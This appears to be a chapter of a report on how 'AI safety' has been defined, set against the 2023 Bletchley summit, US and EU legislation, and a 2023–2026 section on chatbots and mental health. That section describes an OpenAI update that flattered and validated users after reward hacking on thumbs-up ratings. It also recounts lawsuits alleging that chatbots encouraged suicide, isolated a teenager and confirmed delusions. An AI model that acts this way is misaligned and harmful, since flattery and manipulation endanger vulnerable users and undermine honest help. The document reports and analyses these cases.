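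The document also moves the boundary between safety and security. It defines "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attacks, such as the theft of a model. If the thief then uses the model to design a poison, the document counts the poisoning under safety. Under the engineering distinction, both the theft and the poisoning belong to security because they are deliberate.

| British document | What it treats as safety | Where biased decisions belong |
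|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the summit | Any harm from AI | Inside the definition, outside the agenda |
| Discussion paper | No definition, but three groups of risk | Under societal harms, and partly under alignment |
| Bletchley Declaration | Mainly misuse and loss of control at the frontier | Next to safety, as a separate concern |
| Founding document of the institute | Any harm from AI | Inside the definition and among the planned tests |

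None of the four documents sets an acceptable level of risk or names anyone to set it. The institute was not a regulator, would not decide whether companies could release a model, and did not intend to declare any system "safe". The factory that ran the robot cell had to meet a regulator's figures, but these documents only listed harms and invited AI companies to cooperate.

### The case for a broad definition

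The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, had asked for a broad definition before the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) welcomed the money that the government was spending on AI safety, but called for an "expansive" meaning that would reflect the variety of harms. The report distinguishes four types:

- *Accidental* harms happen when a system fails or does something unexpected.
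- *Misuse* harms happen when people use a system maliciously.
- *Supply chain* harms come from making the system, as when a developer underpays the people who label its data.
- *Structural* harms come from the way AI changes society and the economy, as when it weakens democratic institutions.

Only the first type resembles an accident as Amodei and colleagues define the term. Supply chain harms can occur even if nobody runs the system.

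In a national survey of the British public that the Ada Lovelace Institute published in June 2023, most people had concerns about a broad range of AI systems, including ones that influence hiring or determine welfare benefits. In October, the institute's *Mission critical* (2023) described the summit's agenda as focused mainly on technical ways to avoid hypothetical "extreme risks", though it noted that the agenda had broadened a little in the preceding weeks. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the spread of AI through society was one of four main subjects discussed at the summit.

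Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the best-known argument for a broad meaning of AI safety in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, July 2023). According to a summary by Lazar's research group, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrow technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI's risks within the social systems that AI belongs to. They started from research showing that people use advanced digital technologies, if nobody stops them, to gain power and profit at the expense of "human rights, social justice, and democracy", and concluded that making AI safe means reducing the risks to those values too.

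Supporters of this view cite safety engineering in its favor. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list from a New York research institute, points to the field's long experience of treating people and technology as one system. That experience supports a broad view of what causes harm, but it does not settle what counts as harm. After the crash in Tempe, investigators blamed Uber's management for contributing to a death, but they did not treat poor management as a harm in itself. To argue from a wide range of causes to a wide range of harms, Lazar and Nelson need a further premise, such as Leveson's rule that a loss is whatever stakeholders find unacceptable. The question in their title, "on whose terms", is then the right one, because different stakeholders will name different losses.

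Two weeks after Bletchley, AI safety researchers met with people who study fairness, accountability and ethics, at a meeting Lazar helped to organise (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, Lazar came away thinking that setting a goal like "safety" well requires combining deep technical work with an understanding of incentives and power.

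### The case for separate names

John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought the Bletchley signatories had used "safety" too broadly. He told Science in Parliament for its article *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that they had extended the word from avoiding catastrophe to securing human rights and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. He called the result a "highly unstructured list of concerns" and said its value might be largely symbolic until somebody turned it into regulation.

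His reading of the Declaration is debatable. The signatories listed safety next to human rights and mentioned the development goals as something AI might help achieve. But they also called for AI that is "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which makes the other qualities sound like parts of safety. His complaint applies more clearly to the government's own definition, which covers preventing every kind of harm from AI without ranking the harms or setting a threshold, so a regulator cannot tell from it where to begin.

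Albergotti (2024), technology editor of the news site Semafor, made a practical objection in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. He compared AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine OSHA also preventing discrimination, retraining workers who lose their jobs, checking that every company's products are safe, and cutting carbon emissions. He argued that no agency or profession could do all that, and that the people who keep criminals from making bioweapons probably should not also decide how ethnically diverse a chatbot's pictures are.

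Albergotti's comparison with workplace safety is a good argument against giving one agency every task, but different harms can be called "safety" without one agency handling them all. The British institute meant to draw on national security experts to assess weapons risks, and on existing research programmes about responsible AI to assess discrimination. Workplace safety is also less purely physical than Albergotti suggests, since the international standard on psychosocial risks covers harassment and isolation. His comparison does show that the law can protect people from a harm without calling it "safety", since American workers who suffer discrimination can go to a different agency. In Britain, however, the Ada Lovelace Institute worried that the patchwork of regulators left significant gaps, so a harm excluded from "safety" might not be covered by any of them.

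Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction since the early 2000s, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different problems and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, advised people to name the danger they mean, such as deepfakes. A person can accept these arguments for precision and care equally about both problems. An engineer analysing the biased hiring tool needs data on applicants' qualifications and a standard of equal treatment, while somebody testing whether a model can help make a pathogen needs biologists and secure facilities.

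Engineers also had doubts about the broader meaning. In *AI Safety*, an article in the newsletter of a British club for safety-critical systems, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether their profession could realistically take on harms that are intangible but have large moral, social and economic effects. McDermid had been on the expert panel that commented on the government's discussion paper. A year after the article, Habli and Fearnley argued that the meaning of "safety" had gradually widened.

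Another objection was political. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti of a worry that conservatives would see AI safety as "woke AI" if it included contested matters like content moderation. Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as Black men, and advocates worried that such incidents hurt the whole AI safety movement. On this view, disputes over such images could reduce support even for protection against bioweapons, which hardly anyone opposes.

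Nelson answered in the same article that the broad meaning came first. She said that university researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always worked with it, and that the British were the ones changing the word's meaning by narrowing it to technical problems in future systems. She added that concerns such as young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers had some support from both American parties.

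Trust and safety teams did use "safety" broadly, as Nelson says, but "AI safety" was a different phrase, and most people who used it before 2015 were thinking of catastrophes. Her description of the British position fits the summit's agenda better than the institute's founding document, which includes the mental and social harms she wanted covered. By then American officials were openly using the broad sense. On the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on the "full spectrum" of AI risk, from threats to humanity to threats against vulnerable individuals. She gave the example of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit pictures, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

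### The dispute between ethics and safety researchers

The argument over the word reflected a quarrel between people who study how automated systems harm people now and people who fear an all-powerful machine. Journalists often described the quarrel as a split in one field. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejected that description in *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical* (2023). A schism divides something that was once whole, and in her view the two groups had never belonged to the same project. Albergotti is no ally of hers, but he agrees on the history. He writes that people working on bias and surveillance until recently saw themselves as belonging to entirely separate fields.

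The ethics researchers mainly objected that talk of extinction diverts attention from people AI is already harming. Lulu Shi, an Oxford researcher, told Science in Parliament that the focus on long-term risks was dangerous for this reason, citing surveillance technologies that punish marginalised groups. Her colleague Brent Mittelstadt asked why governments were so reluctant to regulate harms that researchers already understood and knew how to address. In *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, Amnesty International worried that the declaration's signatories were paying "mere lip service to human rights".

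The charge depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. British officials left bias off the summit's agenda but sent it to other forums, and the summit's critics did not show that those forums would have done more without the summit. Mittelstadt's question is harder to answer. Britain's equality and data protection laws already applied to biased decisions, but the Ada Lovelace Institute said they did not protect people properly. The government also relied on a voluntary agreement with companies to test frontier models, even though it had made these the summit's focus. A general reluctance to add binding rules may therefore explain more than a lack of attention does.

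Ethics researchers disagreed about the word "safety". Lazar and Nelson wanted to broaden it, while others thought it would weaken any cause it was applied to. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) urged people who care about AI's present harms to resist the label. Brian Chen was policy director of Data & Society, whose reading list recommends Lazar and Nelson's article. His argument rests on a history of American policing by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence". By Murakawa's account, this promise led reformers to make police procedures fairer instead of questioning what the police lawfully did, and it helped to enlarge the prisons. Chen feared that opponents of mass data collection and worker surveillance would likewise end up with only audits and reporting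 forms.

The risk he describes in his analogy is real, but safety regulation can do more than improve procedures. HSE, for instance, rules out some risks almost regardless of the benefits. The people who write AI safety rules decide whether to include such a limit.

Deepak P. (2024), a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, was more concerned in *AI Safety* that harmful systems would gain a good reputation. He gives the example of a woman whom a hiring program rejects for reasons connected with her sex. The program has no bug and nobody has hacked it. She would have to prove the discrimination, but without an explanation of the decision she may never suspect it. Since the new safety initiatives did not require companies to explain decisions to the public, he argued, a company could call such a program safe as long as the harm stayed invisible. The British institute planned to test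 for this kind of discrimination, which weakens his claim that the initiatives made hardly any practical effort. But the institute concentrated on the most advanced systems and relied on companies to cooperate, so it could easily have missed an ordinary hiring program.

People worried about extinction also had complaints. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people in the field of AI bias had been "very scornful" of the danger. He guessed that they were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to destroy that work. Chen reports the opposite suspicion, that people who warn of extinction are distracting the public from their own financial interest in AI. Neither theory explains much, because Lazar and Nelson gave reasons for a broad definition that were unrelated to sabotage, and the signatories of the 2023 statement included climate scientists, philosophers and others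 with no AI company to promote.

Some researchers on each side thought the quarrel unnecessary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who studies catastrophic risk, welcomed the Declaration in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), partly because it placed a strong responsibility on the well-resourced companies developing the most advanced AI. Many ethics researchers wanted this too. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* attributes past conflict to different priorities and preferred solutions, and identifies a large overlap in what the groups want from AI. They still disagree about priorities, though, and a government with a limited budget has to choose between them.

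### Fair loans and weapons in three legal texts

Lawmakers have to be more exact than summit delegates, because companies need to know which duties apply to them. Two examples show how differently lawmakers defined safety: a bank's model that charges some borrowers more because of their race, and a chatbot that gives a terrorist useful help in making a biological weapon.

The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022 under Nelson's leadership. It sets out five principles but has no legal force. The first is that people should be protected from "unsafe or ineffective systems", and the second is that algorithms should not discriminate against them. Wang describes the safety principle as covering discrimination and bias, but the Blueprint deals with them mainly under the principle on discrimination. The biased lender therefore breaches the Blueprint, chiefly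 its second principle. The chatbot is a less certain case. Under the safety principle, designers should guard against foreseeable uses that they did not intend, which would include making a weapon. But the Blueprint applies to systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, and it was not written with terrorists using chatbots in mind.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in August 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Developers would have had to guard against "critical harms", such as a model helping someone to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, or to carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

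The biased lender is outside the bill, however much money its customers lose. Suppose that it overcharges 500,000 people by $1,200 each:

500,000 × $1,200 = $600 million

The total exceeds the bill's damage threshold, but the bill counted such losses only if they came from a cyberattack, from conduct by the model that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or from a comparably grave threat to public safety. SB 1047 was closer to the engineering baseline than the Blueprint in that it dealt mainly with deaths, injuries and damaged property. It differed from that baseline in covering only the largest losses and in including deliberate attacks.

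Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, so it could miss small specialised models that were just as dangerous and apply strict rules to large ones doing harmless work. He did not dispute that catastrophic misuse was a matter of safety.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, names "safety" separately from "health" and "fundamental rights" among the things it aims to protect. It classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, mainly because a wrong or biased score can violate their rights. The most capable general-purpose models, including those behind some chatbots, come under a different heading, "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for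 military purposes.

| Text | Biased lending model | Chatbot that helps to make a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | Covered, mainly as discrimination | Arguably covered as safety, but perhaps out of scope |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Not covered | Covered as safety, if the model is large enough |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Covered, mainly as a threat to fundamental rights | Covered as a systemic risk, if the model is capable enough |

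None of the three texts puts the biased lender mainly under safety. Officials used the broadest definitions in speeches, introductions and mission statements, but separated the harms when they drafted duties. The EU Act names the harms separately but covers them with the same reporting duty. A company that sells a high-risk system must report a "serious incident" to the authorities if the system has killed someone, badly damaged property or the environment, or breached laws that protect fundamental rights.

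Deepak P. thinks the enthusiasm for AI safety still influenced the Act. He points out that "safety" in the 2021 draft mostly meant the safety of people and appeared together with health and fundamental rights. In December 2023 the European Parliament announced a deal to ensure that "AI in Europe is safe" and respects fundamental rights, so "safe" now described the technology. His evidence for the later wording is a press release, and the final Act kept the older phrase. The lending model stayed on the high-risk list.

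### A word that groups can share

A *boundary object* is something that several groups use together while each understands it in its own way. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989 in a study of a zoology museum in California. Amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators and biologists contributed to the museum for different reasons, and they could cooperate without agreeing on what a specimen was for. A dead animal with a label could be a trophy or a day's pay to the person who brought it in, and evidence about evolution to the biologist who received it.

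Wang argues that AI safety works this way. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had "safe" in its title and covered civil rights, lost jobs, biological threats and the monitoring of foreign developers. Each group could find its own concern in the order and support it for that reason. This also helps to explain how China, the United States and 26 other countries could sign the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that AI should be safe without having to agree on whether "safe" meant keeping a government's secrets, treating borrowers equally or never escaping human control.

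Wang also warns that this flexibility lets American officials present competition with China as a matter of AI safety. Restrictions on selling advanced chips then look like safety measures, and fewer people ask whether the growing tension between the two countries makes a catastrophe more likely.

The museum's director gave the collectors standard forms for recording where and when they had caught each animal, so the specimens were useful to biologists whatever the collectors thought of them. Governments had no equivalent for AI in 2023. Nobody can add together or compare the results of a bias audit and a test of whether a model helps people make bioweapons, and the word "safety" doesn't help an official with money for only one of them choose between them.

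## Mental and emotional harm becomes a safety test, 2023 to 2026

When Google's researchers scored LaMDA's safety in 2022, they acknowledged that their method missed slow effects such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for future models would check for such dependence. By then ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, some of whom talked to it as they would to a friend or a therapist, and bereaved parents had begun suing developers.

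### Attachment to Replika

In 2017, the company Luka released Replika, a companion chatbot that could act as a friend or romantic partner. *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (Laestadius et al., 2022) analysed 582 posts that users had written about mental health on a Reddit forum. Some users had become dependent on Replika in a way that resembled an unhealthy relationship with a person. They felt that it had its own needs and emotions and that they had to look after it.

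Other Replika users said that the chatbot had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They were thirty of the 1,006 student users surveyed in *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples and colleagues, 2024). The two studies are compatible, since the same product can help some users and harm others. Both relied on users' own accounts and had no comparison group, so neither shows how Replika affects people on average.

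In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Luka removed erotic role-play soon afterwards, and many users wrote that they had lost a partner. Restricting a chatbot can therefore also harm people who have become attached to it.

Researchers were starting to call mental and emotional harm a safety matter. Fearnley and Habli cite two groups who argued in 2024 that safety benchmarks for language models should account for users' mental or emotional wellbeing.

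### Lawsuits over suicide and delusions

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk with invented characters, and he had become deeply attached to one of them. The judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

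Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first suit of this kind against OpenAI in August 2025, after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people close to him when he told it about his mental health. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026. The group includes the Raines' case and had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported the same day that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

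Not all the people in these cases were young. The lawyers' motion to combine the cases discussed eight of them, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death suits. Those who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, a theory discussed in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under this test, acceptable risk would depend on customers' expectations instead of a regulator's numerical limits. The Raines' strict product liability claim depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, though they would still have to prove that the defect caused the death. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, to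 which this stricter law does not apply.

None of the suicides requires a wider definition of safety, because every engineering standard already counts death as a harm. The difference is that the harm now comes through conversation with software. An engineer could analyse the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, much as the NTSB analysed the crash in Tempe. According to his family's lawsuit, he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The engineer would ask what the system detected, what it did next, and whether anyone could have stepped in.

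Delusions also fit the baseline, at least when severe. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT gave them "AI-induced psychosis". AI-induced psychosis is not a recognised diagnosis, but psychosis is severe enough to meet Fearnley and Habli's version of the baseline. Delusions can also endanger people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Their estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case continue alongside his mother's in the state court, partly because encouraging self-harm and encouraging harm to others are different allegations (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).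 The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

Dependence, loneliness and low mood are milder, and the meaning of safety has to widen for them to count as harms. An engineer could still take dependence seriously under the narrower meaning by treating it as a hazard, like a pilot's fatigue. If a teenager confides only in a chatbot, nobody else may notice that he is in danger, which is close to what the Raines allege.

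On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming without basis that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that most of the complaints' examples involve physical harm or something that could lead to it, such as encouraging suicide or giving dangerous medical advice. But the states also mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, and they treat flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. In effect, they accuse OpenAI of offering parents the kind of guarantee that Guide 51 tells committees not to imply.

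### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to, and withdrew it within days because it agreed with and flattered people too much. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and the new reward weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

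This was reward hacking, as when the cleaning robot switched off its camera. The resulting model could validate a user's doubts, stoke anger or encourage rash decisions. Results from OpenAI's usual pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could have blocked the release.

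OpenAI made further changes after launching GPT-5 in August 2025. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI claimed that the new model gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and named long conversations as an area to improve. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it announced that it would soon send conversations showing acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it answers, whichever model the user had chosen.

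### Emotional reliance becomes a standard test

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, contains the clearest change in what a developer tests for. OpenAI already had baseline safety tests for suicide and self-harm. For all future models, it added "emotional reliance" and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to these tests. It defines emotional reliance as signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

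The table, from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 by the share of replies that another model judged to follow the company's rules.

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health emergencies | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |

OpenAI warn that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, because they deliberately chose difficult conversations. The improvement may also look larger than it is, because the company used its own detailed guides to good and bad replies both to train the model and to measure its progress. The share of replies that broke the rules on emotional reliance fell by about 95 per cent, but clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found only 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies on that subject. The two comparisons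 start from different models, so the figures need not agree, but the clinicians' figure is the more conservative estimate.

All these figures, like LaMDA's safety score, measure what the model writes, not whether users feel better, see their friends more often or survive a crisis.

Other developers made similar changes. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Anthropic's *Protecting the Well-Being of Our Users* (December 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but did so in only 86 per cent of longer test conversations. The lower score in longer conversations matters because the lawsuits describe relationships that developed over weeks or months.

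In 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages to apply its protections for teenagers, and in February it retired GPT-4o, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). The company tells models to direct people who talk of harming themselves towards help, and it may notify the police of an imminent threat to someone else. Michael Lines, a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt, wants a court to make ChatGPT automatically end any conversation about self-harm. Nobody has shown whether this would save more lives than the current policy. It would stop the model from making things worse, but it might also cut off a person who has nobody else to talk to at that moment.

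### A small share of 800 million people

OpenAI's October post estimated that, in a given week, 0.07 per cent of users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same person can appear in more than one group, so the shares cannot be added together.

The post gave no total number of users, but earlier that month the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put it at 800 million a week. For suicidal planning or intent, that gives:

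800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The number is uncertain for a reason that OpenAI explain in a footnote. When something is rare, even an accurate detector may pick out many people who do not have it. Suppose that 800,000 users really express suicidal intent in a week, and that the detector finds 90 per cent of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags just 0.06 per cent of everybody else:

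correctly flagged: 800,000 × 0.9 = 720,000

wrongly flagged: 799,200,000 × 0.0006 ≈ 480,000

The total is again 1.2 million, but two in five of the people counted were never at risk, and the detector missed 80,000 others who were at risk.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's distress. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, and any service with 800 million users will have many such people among them. Some may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in crisis. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without it.

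If ChatGPT responded well to 99 per cent of 1.2 million such users, 12,000 people a week would still get a bad reply. Nobody knows how often a bad reply leads to a death, so that figure cannot be compared with HSE's limits for risks of death.

### The patients who did not exist

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested character-based chatbots on patients simulated by GPT-4o, with no human participants. Fearnley and Habli cite the study as evidence that chatbots harm people's mental health, writing that it found a deterioration in over 34.4 per cent of "participants" who regularly talked with the chatbots.

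Qiu and colleagues gave the language model profiles based on psychologists' descriptions of patients with symptoms of depression, delusion or psychosis. Each simulated patient filled in a standard questionnaire, talked with a character on Character.AI for ten rounds, and then filled it in again with the conversation as a reference. The characters were a possessive demon, the Joker, a sadistic villain called Sukuna and a domineering chief executive. Another program changed the subject when a topic was exhausted and steered the conversation towards sensitive topics to look for weaknesses.

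For each disorder and each of two conversation styles, the researchers ran 96 conversations. They counted a patient as worse if the score rose at all:

deterioration rate = conversations after which the score rose ÷ all conversations

The lowest of the six averages was 34.4 per cent, or 33 of 96 conversations, for depression in the style that favours quick replies. The highest was 94.8 per cent, for delusions in the other style.

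A rise of one point is a very low threshold. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27, and clinicians regard a change of five points as meaningful. In the second style, 43 of the 96 simulated patients had a higher depression score after the conversation, but only ten had a rise of five points or more, and seven of those ten had been talking to the chief executive.

The experiment also did not compare these patients with similar ones who had talked to a kinder character or to nobody. Fearnley and Habli add that deterioration was especially common in vulnerable users, but the study could not establish that either, because every simulated patient was vulnerable.

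Qiu and colleagues also built a safeguard, EmoGuard, which reads the conversation every three turns and advises the character on how to respond. The share of simulated patients whose depression rose by five points or more after talking to the chief executive fell from 9.4 per cent without EmoGuard to zero with it. But in the first experiment, which also had no safeguard, the share for the same character and style was 29.2 per cent. Because the result varied this much without EmoGuard, the drop to zero is weaker evidence for the safeguard than it appears.

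EmoAgent is like a crash test, which can show a car maker which design breaks more bones but not how many drivers will crash next year. Simulated patients let developers try out dangerous conversations without endangering anyone. But engineers have spent decades checking crash dummies against real injuries, and nobody has done the same for GPT-4o's simulation of a depressed person.

### Studies of real users

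The best evidence on real people comes from experiments that randomly assign them to different conditions, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They varied whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject.

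The type of chatbot and conversation made only modest differences, some of them unexpected. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose any subject, but they tended to depend less on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

The amount of use was more clearly associated with bad outcomes. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But the researchers asked everyone for only a few minutes of use a day and did not randomly assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment also could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

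Two other studies of 2025 found benefits. One, Heinz and colleagues' *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Half of the 210 participants, all adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, were given the chatbot for four weeks while the rest waited. Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. The 3.5-point difference is encouraging, but the trial compared Therabot with no treatment, and staff monitored the chatbot's messages, a safeguard that users of general-purpose chatbots don't have.

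De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. Over a week, it relieved loneliness each day. A week is too short to show whether people start to neglect their friends, which is the main worry about dependence.

Longer exposure gave a less favourable result. In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025), some of them at the British government's AI institute, report trials with 3,532 people in which they made a model more or less relationship-seeking. Users became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, but a month of extensive use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. People may therefore keep wanting a companion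 that does them no measurable good, which is a reason to worry about dependence even if their mood does not worsen.

These trials can say almost nothing about suicide. The American suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year, so among 981 people over four weeks the expected number of deaths would be:

981 × 14/100,000 × 4/52 ≈ 0.01

If chatbots doubled the risk, the expected number would still be only 0.02. Researchers are therefore learning most about the milder effects, because the severe harms in the lawsuits are too rare for an experiment of this size to detect. Investigators have to study those harms through individual cases and very large sets of records, as they do for rare side effects of medicines.

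### Where the law sets the threshold

Fearnley and Habli also find evidence of a lower threshold for harm in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans certain manipulative systems. They quote it as covering systems that cause "physical or psychological harm", but those words come from the European Commission's 2021 draft. The Act adopted in 2024 refers instead to "significant harm", which, according to its preamble, includes sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests.

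The final wording therefore covers more kinds of harm than the draft, but only if the harm is severe enough. The ban also applies only if the system manipulates people or exploits a vulnerability, such as their age or a disability, in a way that distorts their behaviour. It might cover a chatbot that pressures a lonely teenager into harming himself, but not one that leaves someone in a slightly worse mood. Fearnley and Habli cite an argument that lawyers should read "psychological harm" broadly, but the ban no longer contains that phrase.

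American states have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. In California, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while in New York the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

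China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 treated dependence as a problem in itself. It called for providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction.

| Law | Which harm or condition matters | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
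| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Significant harm through manipulation or an exploited vulnerability | Keep the system off the market |
| New York's companion law | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Refer users to crisis services, and remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
| California's SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Refer users to crisis services, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
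| China's draft rules | Suicide, extreme emotions and dependence | Monitor users, remind them to pause after two hours, and have a person take over if they talk of suicide |

The two American laws mainly address a baseline harm. Their reminders might reduce dependence, but a company does not break either law merely because a user becomes lonely or attached. The Chinese draft had much broader requirements, which would intrude on the privacy of all users, including the many who are well, because a provider can only assess everyone's emotions and dependence by analysing what they say in private.

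Fearnley and Habli report Osman's (2025) point that current laws and regulations do not define psychological harm. Without a definition, it is very difficult to determine which risks cause such harm, and therefore which rules would reduce people's exposure to them. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological harm" but does not define psychological harm.

In England, a person who sues for negligence over a purely mental injury must generally show a recognised psychiatric illness, not just grief or distress. That test would cover psychosis but not loneliness. It suits compensation claims, because a doctor can examine someone who is already ill, but a regulator who wants to prevent harm needs to act earlier. A five-point change on a depression questionnaire could serve as a warning sign. However, someone would have to decide how many such changes are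 acceptable, and the questionnaire does not measure attachment to a chatbot.

In the meantime, developers write their own definitions. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether its model's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. These clinicians agreed with one another between 71 and 77 per cent of the time.

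## Governments drop or narrow the word, 2025 to 2026

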